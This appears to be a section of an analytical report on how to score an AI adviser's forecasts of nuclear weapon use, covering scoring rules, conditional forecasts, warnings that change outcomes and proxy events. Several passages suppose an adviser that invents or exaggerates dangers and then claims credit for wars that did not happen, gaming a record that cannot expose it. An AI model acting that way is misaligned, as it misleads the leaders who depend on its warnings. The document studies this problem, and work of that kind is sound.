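Scoring every forecast with the Brier score is limited by the same shortage of cases. If an adviser forecasts 5% when the true probability is 1%, its expected penalty is the square of the gap, or 0.0016 per forecast.

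Compare an adviser who puts the yearly chance of nuclear use at 5% with one who correctly says 1%, scoring each by squared error, so that lower is better. In a quiet year the exaggerator scores 0.0025 and the accurate adviser scores 0.0001, a gap of only 0.0024. In a year with a nuclear use, the exaggerator scores 0.9025 and the accurate adviser scores 0.9801, so the exaggerator gains 0.0776. One use therefore cancels the accurate adviser's lead from 32 quiet years.

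An adviser that always puts the risk at zero benefits even more. Its Brier score is perfect until the first nuclear use and still respectable afterwards. The table shows four advisers that each repeat a single forecast every year for a century, first with no nuclear use and then with a use in one of the 100 years, as expected if the true annual risk is 1%.

| Yearly forecast | Brier score, 100 quiet years | Brier score, 99 quiet years and one use |
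|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0115 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0180 |

Even after a nuclear war that it had called impossible, the always-zero adviser scores only 0.0001 worse than the adviser that had the risk exactly right, and better than the one that said 5%. In general, saying zero adds $p^2$ to the expected penalty compared with stating the true risk $p$, and stating more than twice the true risk adds more than that.

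The lack of cases makes it hard to expose complacent advisers as well as alarmist ones. A government that chose its adviser today by Brier score alone would pick one that had never warned of anything.

*The problem with the Brier score* argues from examples like this that nobody should trust the score to choose between forecasts of very rare events. The score depends on the difference between the forecast and the outcome, whereas people tend to compare small probabilities by their ratio. Lowering a forecast from 1% to zero changes it very little in absolute terms, but it turns a small danger into an impossible one. The main alternative, the *logarithmic score*, takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and reverses its sign. An adviser that had said zero would get an infinite penalty at the first nuclear use. This rule is surely better, but until the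 first use, the always-zero adviser has the best possible score under it too.

Combining nuclear forecasts with easier ones gives a longer record but hides performance on the forecasts that matter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are close to coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the coin flips gets an average score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One with no skill on the rare events that does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips gets about 0.1, so it looks like the better forecaster. An AI adviser's good overall score could therefore be very weak evidence that its nuclear warnings are accurate.

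### The forecaster's dilemma

If quiet years are so uninformative, it is tempting to skip them and ask who saw the catastrophes coming. People do this all the time. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public. (The scientists won their appeal.)

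Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if a forecaster's reputation depends only on the occasions when disaster struck, its best strategy is always to predict disaster. An adviser that gave a 100% chance of nuclear use every day would have a perfect Brier score if it were scored only on the days when somebody used a nuclear weapon.

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor a forecaster who exaggerates. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and random scatter. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time. Over all the observations, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of observations, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. In most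 of those observations the scatter happened to be upward, which favors a forecaster who always errs upward. The effect disappears when the process is very predictable, which nuclear crises are not.

Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only real remedy is to score all the cases. To give extremes more emphasis without encouraging exaggeration, they examine *weighted scoring rules*. Some of these apply when a forecaster gives probabilities for a whole range of outcomes, such as how much rain will fall. Each possible amount gets a Brier score, based on the forecast probability that the rain will stay below it. A weighted score counts only the high amounts, such as those above 50 millimetres, but it counts them on dry days as well as wet ones. A forecaster that predicts a flood every day therefore gets a worse score whenever there is no flood. In the simulation, these scores rank the perfect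 forecaster first again and the extremist last.

But the weighted scores added little power to tell good forecasts from bad, a benefit Lerch and colleagues call "rather limited". When they scored four economic models on American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011, the weighted scores ranked the models much as ordinary scores did, generally with weaker statistical evidence for the differences. In one of their experiments, raising the threshold made the tests increasingly likely to favour the wrong forecast. Once the threshold is above everything in the data, whichever forecaster gave the extreme region less probability gets the better score, so the always-zero adviser again has the advantage.

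Counting quiet years is already about as good as a test can be. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies to a choice between two fully specified explanations of the data. Among tests with the same rate of wrongful rejections, none has more power than one based on the ratio of the probabilities that the two explanations gave to the data. For a yes-or-no event with a constant risk, that test amounts to counting how often the event happened. The waits are therefore long because there are few cases, not because the score is poorly chosen.

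Later work has improved the tools without removing this limit. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to apply their remedy to forecasts that consist of a single number. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) provides a way by splitting the squared error into parts for different ranges of outcomes. Each part still gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. The split score showed that one of two systems with almost the same overall error was significantly better at high values, but this was in an artificial example with plenty of high values.

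Taggart also shows how easily a forecaster can exploit a badly chosen set of cases. Suppose a weather agency compares two systems only on days when at least one of them predicts 20 millimetres of rain. If the person running the second system can see the first one's forecast, they can raise their own to 20 whenever they expect to win the comparison, and so choose which days count.

A more pessimistic reply comes from Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), whose *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* proves that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts by how they treat the most extreme outcomes. They mix the true distribution with a very small share of another that has a much heavier tail. The mixture's tail is quite different from the true one, but its expected score can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. Because the result concerns expected scores, even unlimited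 data would not solve the problem.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proves that combining several scoring rules does not help either, and proposes checking directly whether forecasts of extremes are calibrated. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds that training a model on a weighted score does not guarantee that it will pass this check.

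Little of this applies to nuclear use, which is a yes-or-no event with no range of outcomes to weight. An adviser could instead forecast the number of deaths from nuclear weapons in war, but that number has been zero every year since 1945, so there would be no high values to score.

### Does Bayesian updating avoid the problem?

One might object that the 59-year wait comes from insisting on a pass-or-fail test. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what they believe before seeing the data, and adjusts it as each case comes in, so every quiet year provides some evidence immediately.

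Bayesian updating still works here. Suppose a leader is choosing between an adviser that puts the chance of nuclear use at 10% per crisis and one that puts it at 1%, and that one of the two is right. Twenty crises without nuclear use have a probability of 12% if the first adviser is right and 82% if the second is, so they favour the second by a factor of 6.7. A leader who began undecided should now give the first adviser a 13% chance of being right, but a leader who began 95% sure that the first adviser was right should still be 74% sure.

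The record does little to expose smaller exaggerations. If one adviser says 2% and the other says 1%, twenty crises, which took more than half a century to accumulate, favor the lower figure by a factor of only 1.2. The undecided leader's confidence in the higher figure falls from 50% to 45%.

The prior matters just as much to someone estimating the yearly risk directly. Winkler and his co-authors use the beta distribution, a convenient family of priors that one can think of as imaginary past data. A prior of Beta($a$, $b$) is worth having already seen $a$ events in $a+b$ trials. After $n$ further trials without an event, the average estimate becomes

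$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

The next table applies this to the 81 quiet years, with priors chosen purely as examples.

| Starting estimate of yearly risk | Years of data the prior is worth | Estimate after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.55% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The first two people start with the same estimate of the risk and see the same history, but their final estimates differ by a factor of five because one held the starting estimate more firmly. They can't determine from the record how firmly they should have held it.

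Using a prior meant to reflect no knowledge doesn't solve this. Winkler and colleagues compare several such priors and find that they give very different results when the event has never happened. With 20 trials, the number of crises in Kroenig's data, the upper 95% limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on the prior. The priors are also implausible, since they imply a 50% chance that the probability of nuclear use in a typical crisis is above one half, which few people believe.

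They advise putting everything one knows into the prior and being candid about it. In Casey's case, they could ask medical experts and look at how the test worked. Experts disagree much more about nuclear use, as Kennedy's and Bundy's figures for the same crisis show, and 20 quiet crises are too few to bring their estimates together. If leaders have relied on the adviser for years, their prior may also come partly from its earlier warnings. They would then be checking the adviser against beliefs it had helped to form.

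## If a warning is followed by no war, was the warning wrong?

In autumn 2022, US intelligence reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in the city of Kherson. The encirclement never happened, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. That outcome doesn't show whether 50% was too high. Human analysts made this estimate, but a similar warning from an AI adviser would be just as hard to score.

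### The autumn 2022 estimate

Sanger's *Biden's Armageddon Moment*, published in the New York Times in March 2024, reports that the CIA warned the likelihood of nuclear use might rise to 50% or more if Ukrainian forces destroyed the Russian defensive lines and looked as if they might try to retake Crimea. Hennigan (2024) gives the odds as 50-50 if the Ukrainians breached the defence of Crimea. Bob Woodward's *War*, published later that year, gives a different condition. According to the Associated Press article *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, Woodward puts the chance at 50% if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson, up from earlier estimates of 5% and then 10%.

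An intercepted conversation may have caused the jump. According to 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022*, which draws on New York Times reporting, American intelligence overheard Russian general Sergey Surovikin discussing the use of tactical nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnieper and reaching Crimea.

The assessment is still secret, but Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has confirmed the figure on the record. In The Dartmouth's *Jake Sullivan thinks ‘a lot’ about what ‘we could’ve done differently’* (2025), he recalls senior intelligence officials telling Biden that the chance was 50-50 if there was a "catastrophic collapse of Russian lines". In Schneider's interview, *Jake Sullivan*, he called it a coin toss and added that Putin would also have to feel in danger of losing the war. NBC Bay Area reported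 that William Burns, then director of the CIA, spoke in 2024 of a "genuine risk" but gave no number. Both men have an interest in defending how they handled the crisis, and a high estimate helps them answer critics who think Washington was too cautious. Still, Sullivan's figure matches the earlier press reports.

Most of the public doubts have been about the intelligence behind the figure. In November 2022, Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN that people who had read an assessment of Russian officers' nuclear discussions said it was "not a high confidence product". Some officials thought it might have taken the conversations out of context. Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, adds that Putin took no part in the discussions. Chatham House (2023) argued that Putin's public threat of 21 September, which alarmed many people in the West, was neither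 new nor escalatory.

Stein (2024), in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?*, objects to any such number. She argues that an estimate of likelihood is valid only with enough cases to generate a probability distribution, and no conventional war has ever turned nuclear through miscalculation. Her standard would rule out an estimate of 1% as well as one of 50%, but leaders deciding which weapons to send would still have to judge the danger.

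The Biden administration took the warning seriously. Biden sent Putin a message about the "catastrophic consequences" of nuclear use and asked Chinese president Xi Jinping to warn him too. On 21 October defence secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart that the United States would reconsider its limits on arms for Ukraine if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Woodward's *Excerpts From 'War'* describes Sullivan and the military chiefs working through possible American responses move by move. Arms deliveries to Ukraine continued, but secretary of state Antony Blinken later acknowledged that fear of escalation was part of the reason for withholding long-range weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

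On 9 November Russia announced its withdrawal from Kherson and the rest of the west bank of the Dnieper, and some 30,000 troops crossed the river over three nights, according to the newsletter National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026). The Ukrainians retook the city without surrounding the Russian force, and they did not go on to threaten Crimea.

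### When the condition never occurs

The estimate was a *conditional forecast*, a probability that one event will happen if another does. The Ukrainians did not encircle the Russians, so there is no outcome to score. If they had, the outcome would have been either nuclear use or none, but that single outcome would have revealed very little, because a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way.

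A better scoring rule can't fix this. Suppose two worlds are identical except that the chance of nuclear use after an encirclement is 50% in one and 1% in the other. If the Russians withdraw before they are encircled, the same events happen with the same probability in both worlds. A scoring rule uses only the forecast and the events, so it must give an adviser's 50% forecast the same score in both worlds, even though the forecast is right in the first and 50 times too high in the second.

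It is tempting to count the forecast as a miss, since nobody used a nuclear weapon. But this would penalise honesty. Let $a$ be the chance that the condition occurs and $p$ the chance of nuclear use if it does. If the scorekeeper records a zero whenever the condition fails, an adviser that announces $q$ has an expected Brier score of

$$a\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]+(1-a)q^2$$

which is lowest when $q=ap$. If the chance of encirclement was 20% and the chance of nuclear use after it was 50%, the adviser would get its best expected score by saying 10%.

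That 10% is instead the probability that the Ukrainians would encircle the Russians *and* that Putin would then use a nuclear weapon. Officials seem to have had this overall risk in mind when they said, in CNN's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon*, that nuclear use was perhaps likelier than at any time since the invasion but still not probable. In Mounk's 2025 interview, *Jake Sullivan on National Security*, Sullivan likewise called the risk genuine but "not overwhelming". Both statements are compatible with a conditional estimate of 50%. But people can easily drop the condition when they repeat the estimate. Stein, for example, describes the CIA's estimate simply as a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon.

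The usual solution is to void a conditional forecast if its condition fails. Prediction markets do this by refunding the stakes, so forecasters gain nothing by lowering their estimates towards zero, but they also get no score. The same applies to the critics who, by Sullivan's account, put the chance of nuclear use at 0%, so the withdrawal from Kherson did not prove them right.

Voiding a conditional forecast also requires knowing exactly what the condition was. If it was an encirclement, that never happened, and the forecast is void. If it was a "collapse" of Russian defences, someone could argue that the loss of Kherson was close enough, and the forecast would then be scored against an outcome of no nuclear use. A scorekeeper can't settle this without the text of the assessment.

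Experts think of nuclear escalation as a series of steps, so many nuclear forecasts estimate the chance that a crisis at one step will reach the next. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment ran three workshops at which 36 participants, including nuclear specialists and skilled forecasters, made such estimates for imaginary crises set in 2029. For example, they estimated the chance that a nuclear alert would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon in the region. The participants disagreed profoundly, and no one can check their estimates against events because the crises are fictional.

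### Warnings that change what happens

Even when a warning has no condition attached, leaders may act on it and so change the outcome. Sullivan thinks American pressure and battlefield events both influenced what Russia did in 2022. Sciutto's *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* quotes a senior official who said Chinese and Indian pressure may have helped, but added, "I can't demonstrate this positively". Kühn's *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025) reviews the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and concludes that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can explain Russia's restraint to some degree.

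Suppose an adviser correctly warns that the risk of nuclear use in a crisis is 20%, and leaders respond in a way that cuts it to 2%. If this happens in ten crises, the chance that all ten end without nuclear use is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. Suppose another adviser also warns of a 20% risk in ten crises, but the risk was 2% from the start and the response makes no difference. The chance that all ten end without nuclear use is again 82%.

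The first adviser's warnings were very valuable, because without the response there was an 89% chance of at least one nuclear use. The second adviser invented the danger but has the same record, and more crises would not help tell the two apart. A dishonest adviser could claim credit for every war that didn't happen.

A test that counts quiet crises would eventually reject both advisers. If the risk were 20% per crisis, the probability of 14 quiet crises in a row would be only 4.4%, which is below the usual 5% cutoff. The honest adviser's warnings were all accurate when it gave them, yet it has a 75% chance of reaching 14 quiet crises and being wrongly rejected as an exaggerator.

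A warning can also make war more likely. Suppose the risk is 1%, but an adviser says it is 30%, so leaders put their nuclear forces on alert. Perkovich, in his paper for the Nautilus Institute, explains that a state may do this to prepare an attack, send a message or protect its weapons from a first strike, and that others find it very difficult to tell which. If the other side fears an attack and alerts its own forces, the risk might rise to 5%.

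In 95% of such crises no war follows, and the adviser is rightly seen as alarmist. War follows in the other 5%, which makes the warning look correct, but on these figures four out of five of those wars would not have happened without the alert.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a predictive model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the outcomes its own use produces.

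A nuclear adviser may have no stable forecast to give, or may have more than one. The table assumes that leaders act whenever the adviser states a risk of 5% or more.

| Effect of acting | Adviser says | Leaders | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk from 20% to 2% | 20% | Act | 2% |
| Cuts the risk from 20% to 2% | 2% | Do nothing | 20% |
| Raises the risk from 1% to 5% | 1% | Do nothing | 1% |
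| Raises the risk from 1% to 5% | 5% | Act | 5% |

If leaders' response to a warning lowers the risk, neither a 20% nor a 2% forecast comes true. Developers who retrained the adviser on past outcomes would teach it to say 2%, leaders would stop responding, and the risk would return to 20%. If the response provokes the other side, a forecast of either 1% or 5% would come true. An adviser that always said 5% would then be perfectly calibrated while making nuclear war five times as likely as if it had said 1%. Good calibration therefore rules out harmful exaggeration only if the warnings don't affect the danger.

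### Separate forecasts for acting and not acting

One remedy is to ask the adviser for two probabilities of war, one if leaders act and one if they don't. People already reason this way about nuclear danger. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a history of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks among Kennedy's advisers favoured the option most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favoured the option least likely to end in nuclear war.

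Scoring would be fairer to an honest adviser if it gave separate forecasts for responding and for doing nothing. When it says "20% if you do nothing, 2% if you respond" and leaders respond, the scorekeeper can compare the peaceful outcomes that follow with the 2% forecast. Asking for both figures would also help leaders notice a response that might backfire. If an honest adviser thought an alert would raise the risk of war from 1% to 5%, it would have to tell them.

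Only the forecast for the option that leaders choose can be scored. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of war at 20% if leaders do nothing and 2% if they act. If the 20% persuades them to act, nobody can check it, and an adviser that invented it gets the same score as one whose figures are both correct. Leaders might sometimes ignore a warning and so test the 20%, but they would probably do so in crises that they had other reasons to think were mild.

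### Waiting for the archives

Historians can sometimes learn what leaders could not know at the time. In March 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet leaders raised the alert level of their missile forces in the Far East for several days. That September, a Soviet writer with KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear installations were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities. An adviser could reasonably have warned of a strike. But Perkovich cites a later study by Michael Gerson, who found no available evidence that Moscow had ever seriously considered a nuclear attack. Gerson concluded that the Soviets were trying to push Beijing into negotiations.

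Later evidence can also make a crisis look more dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government did not know that Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear weapons. That came out at a conference in Havana in 1992, according to National Security Desk.

Archives could eventually provide ground truth for some questions about 2022. Stein mentions unconfirmed reports that Russia took some tactical weapons out of storage. The officials who spoke to Sciutto had seen no preparations for nuclear use, but they weren't certain they would have noticed them. If an adviser had forecast at the time whether Russia would move its warheads, historians might one day be able to score that forecast. With the same delay as in the Cuban case, that would be in 2052, but Russia may never release the records.

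No archive can show what would have followed an encirclement that never took place. Even a signed order to prepare a strike would not prove that Putin would have gone through with it. The Moscow Times (2022) pointed out that the president alone makes the final decision, and that this is the step outsiders are least likely to detect. Perkovich adds that leaders may not know themselves what they will do if their first plans fail. Historians could still use the documents to estimate the risk better, but their estimate would be a judgment, not a known outcome. The long dispute over the submarine B-59 suggests that they might not agree on an estimate.

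### Comparing crises with different responses

Another approach is to compare similar crises in which leaders responded differently, as they did at two points in the war in Ukraine. In 2022 Washington held back long-range weapons, partly because it feared escalation. In November 2024 Biden let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles at military targets inside Russia. Putin lowered the official threshold for nuclear use and launched a new missile that could carry nuclear warheads, but Stein writes that Russia did not take any tactical nuclear weapons out of storage.

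Washington may have been bolder in late 2024 than in the autumn of 2022 partly because the danger was lower. The Russians were retreating in 2022 and advancing in 2024, and Stein notes that leaders are far more likely to take risks when they fear losses. The earlier caution may therefore have been justified.

Medical researchers call this *confounding by indication*. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a good drug can appear harmful. Suppose a strong response cuts the risk in severe crises from 20% to 4%, and leaders do nothing in mild crises, where the risk is 1%. Crises with a strong response would then end in nuclear use four times as often as the others, even though the response had removed most of the danger.

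Researchers could correct for this if they had a good measure of each crisis's severity that did not come from the adviser's own warnings. For nuclear use, though, the outcomes do not differ. India and Pakistan, for example, have had six violent crises since 1999, and none ended in nuclear use. India's responses ranged from military restraint after the 2008 Mumbai attacks to air strikes in 2019 and 2025. Comparing the crises might show how each response affected the length or spread of the fighting, but not how much it changed the nuclear risk.

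### Why nobody can withhold warnings at random

The cleanest solution would be a randomised experiment. In each crisis, a government would toss a coin to decide whether its leaders saw the adviser's warning, and researchers would later compare how the two groups of crises ended. The groups would be alike on average because the coin, rather than the apparent danger, would decide which leaders got a warning. Researchers could also check forecasts of what would happen if leaders did not act against real outcomes more often.

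No responsible government would toss a coin to decide whether to pass on a nuclear warning. If the coin came up tails, officials who believed there was a 20% chance of nuclear use would have to keep that from the president. Doctors may randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better, and officials who took a nuclear warning seriously would not be unsure whether to pass it on. They would also struggle to keep the warning secret. In 2022 the press was reporting on the Russian officers' discussions by 2 November, a week before Moscow announced the withdrawal.

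The experiment would also need far too many crises. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in risk from 20% to 2% requires about 46 crises in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That would take more than 250 years at the past rate of one nuclear crisis every 2.8 years. About nine of the crises without a warning would end in nuclear use.

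## Can more frequent events stand in for nuclear use?

Scoring an adviser on nuclear use takes so long because cases are so rare. A scorekeeper could score more cases by using a *proxy outcome*, a more frequent event that stands in for nuclear use. It might be a border clash, a new crisis or a nuclear alert, in which a state prepares its nuclear forces for launch. If nuclear wars would usually grow out of events like these, an adviser that consistently overstates their likelihood probably overstates the nuclear danger too.

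Crises of all kinds happen often enough to test an adviser's calibration. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) analyses 470 crises from the International Crisis Behavior project between 1918 and 2015, almost five a year. Of these, 98 (21%) became full-scale wars. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of full-scale war at 42%, double that rate, at the start of every crisis. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the overestimate would need about 35 crises, or about seven years of data. If the adviser instead doubled a 1% yearly risk of nuclear use, a test with the same chance of detecting the error would need more than 900 years of data.

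Armed clashes provide cases even faster. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, got 1,628 cases from 22 countries in just over six years by asking each month whether deaths from fighting would rise more than 30% above their recent level.

### What a proxy needs

A proxy is useful only if its link to the outcome that matters is known and stable. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that they also raised the death rate. Researchers could discover this because they had enough deaths to count. Checking a proxy for nuclear use in the same way would require a record of enough nuclear uses to make the proxy unnecessary.

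The link can also change. Hotlines, new arsenals and new launch procedures alter the chance that a clash or an alert ends in nuclear use, so a link that held in 1970 may not hold now.

A proxy also has to resolve clearly. People can count the dead after a border clash, at least roughly. Alerts are harder to confirm because states may keep them secret. In 2022, American officials were not sure they would have noticed Russian preparations for nuclear use.

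Finally, the proxy should be independent of the adviser. For example, if the adviser forecast an alert and its warning led both sides to alert their forces, the warning would have made the forecast come true. The adviser also should not supply the evidence used to decide whether the forecast event happened.

These requirements conflict. The adviser has little influence on a clash between two distant countries, and journalists will report the deaths, but such a clash has almost no bearing on nuclear use. An alert by a nuclear-armed rival is much closer to nuclear use, but it is harder to observe, and the adviser's own warnings may provoke it.

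### Near crises

One candidate is the *near crisis*, a confrontation just below the level of a crisis. Leaders see a threat to their state's basic values and know they have limited time to respond but, unlike in a crisis, they do not think that fighting has become more likely. Iakhnis and James found 86 near crises between December 1918 and the end of 2015. These include a dispute between Brazil and Argentina over footwear, as well as the Soviet Union's shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and of a Korean airliner in 1983.

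Finding the cases was slow. Two researchers searched the news for each month, the whole team debated the possible cases, and those that remained went through a second check against academic books and articles. Outside experts helped settle the few still in doubt. The researchers agreed more than 85% of the time before comparing notes, which is good for a definition that depends on what leaders perceived. But such a slow process would make it hard to score an AI adviser while a government was still using it.

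Near crises are also rarer than crises, at less than one a year. Iakhnis and James left out those that grew into crises, and may have missed some mild ones that never made headlines. Only about eight of the 86 near crises were between nuclear-armed rivals.

The dataset includes only near crises that did not become crises, so it cannot show how often near crises escalate. Iakhnis and James planned next to collect cases that did escalate.

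The dataset gives a reason to doubt that an adviser who knows what turns disputes into crises also knows what turns crises into wars, let alone nuclear wars. The Middle East accounts for similar shares of near crises (17%) and crises (15%), so the region does little to separate the two. Once a crisis has begun, though, being in the Middle East roughly doubles the estimated chance of full-scale war, from 3.9% to 8.1%. Some other factors matter at both steps. For example, violence triggered 22% of near crises and 46% of crises, and crises that begin violently are also more likely to become wars. Iakhnis and James call these results illustrative and did not test them extensively.

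Escalation may not proceed in order from near crisis to crisis to nuclear use. In January 1995, Russian forces detected a research rocket launched from Norway and briefly feared that it was a missile attack. Iakhnis and James list this as a near crisis, which they define as milder than a crisis, but Chatham House's report on near nuclear use also includes it.

### The last step

Leaving aside false alarms like that one, which can happen without a crisis, the yearly risk of nuclear use is roughly

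$$P(\text{use})=P(\text{crisis})\times P(\text{use}\mid\text{crisis})$$

where the last term is the chance that a crisis, once it has begun, ends in nuclear use. A proxy such as crisis onset tests only the first term.

Suppose the true chance of a nuclear crisis is 30% a year and the true chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use is 1%. The table compares an accurate adviser with two that exaggerate different probabilities.

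| Adviser | Chance of a crisis | Chance of use in a crisis | Yearly risk of use | Expected Brier score on crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| Overstates crises | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.30 |
| Overstates the last step | 30% | 10% | 3% | 0.21 |

The adviser that overstates the last step makes nuclear war look ten times as likely as it is, but gets the same score on crises as the accurate adviser. The adviser that overstates crises makes nuclear war look only twice as likely as it is, but scores worse than both. A government that chose between the two inaccurate advisers by their record on crises would pick the one that exaggerates the risk of nuclear war more.

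More data on crises won't distinguish the two advisers, because they make the same forecast about every crisis. The scorekeeper has to see how crises end to tell them apart, and that again means waiting about 81 years.

Splitting the last step into smaller ones helps a little. If leaders alert their nuclear forces in some crises, a scorekeeper can also check the adviser's forecasts of alerts, so that only its estimate of the chance that an alert leads to nuclear use remains untested. With enough steps, perhaps only a small part of the forecast would remain untested. The benefit depends on how well anyone understands the steps closest to nuclear use.

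### What the Carnegie workshops found

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshops, mentioned earlier for their conditional forecasts, are the most detailed attempt to put numbers on those steps. The three one-day workshops covered North Korea (in Washington), Russia (in London) and China (at Stanford), with 12 to 14 people at each. The 36 participants included forecasters, nuclear specialists, country specialists, and a few psychologists and scientists.

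Each workshop used four imaginary crises between the United States and the country in question, all beginning with 25 deaths. In one, Washington and Seoul announce that American nuclear warheads will return to South Korea. North Korea later fires at allied aircraft, the allies destroy the missile battery responsible, and North Korea attacks the air base where the warheads would go.

The organisers then defined a ladder of six thresholds, with the initial crisis as the lowest. The right-hand column shows roughly how much history there is to check forecasts against.

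| Threshold | Event | Historical record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis, with 25 deaths | Many armed clashes |
| 1 | 100 more deaths | Many, but few between nuclear-armed states |
| 2 | The adversary alerts its nuclear forces | Some alerts |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region | None in war |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon | Only 1945, against a state without any |
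| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state | None |

The participants estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to the next, assuming the crisis had already reached the lower one. They could also add estimates for skipping thresholds, such as going straight from an alert to an attack on a US state. They wrote down their numbers privately, discussed how escalation might happen without revealing them, and could revise them until they handed in their sheets. The forecasts had no deadline except the end of the crisis. "Use" included any detonation outside the adversary's own territory, even a test over the ocean, which many thought was the most likely form of use.

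Small disagreements at each step become enormous when one multiplies the steps together. Someone who puts every step at 10%, and thinks no crisis skips a threshold, gives the top threshold a probability of

$$0.1^5=10^{-5}$$

or one in 100,000. Someone who puts every step at 1% gets

$$0.01^5=10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement at each step has become a 100,000-fold disagreement about all-out nuclear war.

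The participants disagreed much more than that. In one of the China scenarios, their estimates for the top threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. The Carnegie Endowment illustrates the gap by imagining that the crisis happened every second. An observer would wait an average of 11 seconds for an all-out nuclear war by one participant's figures, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. If each participant had assigned equal probabilities to all five steps, the first would have given about 62% per step and the second about 0.006%.

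That is the most extreme case, and differences between very small probabilities probably don't mean much, since someone who says $10^{-15}$ and someone who says $10^{-10}$ both think it will not happen. But the estimates still spanned many orders of magnitude when the organisers ignored the highest and lowest 15%, so they could not tell whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with Russia or China. Subject knowledge made no difference to how likely people thought escalation was.

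Some of the disagreement may come from the method. The organisers acknowledge that a few participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and that making the skipped steps optional may have favoured step-by-step escalation. They still think most of the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about how nuclear crises escalate. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the next month. Their answers showed a similar spread, ranging across seven orders of magnitude.

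The participants also disagreed about which events lead to nuclear war, which matters even more for proxies. The ladder allows 16 routes to the top. On average, participants gave their favourite route a probability of about 70 to 75%, but between them they chose at least five different favourites in every scenario. In one North Korean scenario, a participant was almost certain that an attack on a US state would come straight from the initial crisis, while another was certain that the crisis would pass through every threshold first. If the first participant is right, the attack would come without alerts or rising death tolls, so these would be poor proxies for it.

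The participants also disagreed about whether the early steps in a crisis help predict the later ones. One thought that the four North Korean crises would develop quite differently until somebody used a nuclear weapon, and identically afterwards. Another thought almost the reverse. If the first participant is right, knowing how the crisis started would not help an adviser predict what happens after first use.

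Alerts are the most promising step to score. The Carnegie Endowment considers them relatively well understood, partly because they have happened several times. But the participants' figures implied a 40 to 45% chance that an alert would come before the death toll had risen by 100, so neither alerts nor casualties reliably come first. Interpreting any one alert is a separate problem. Almost no history exists to show whether the optimists or the pessimists are right about the steps after first use.

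### Does skill at ordinary forecasts carry over?

If the last step has no record of its own, leaders might still trust an adviser that forecasts everything else well. AI systems have become very good at forecasting. *ForecastBench*, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, compares them with superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind.

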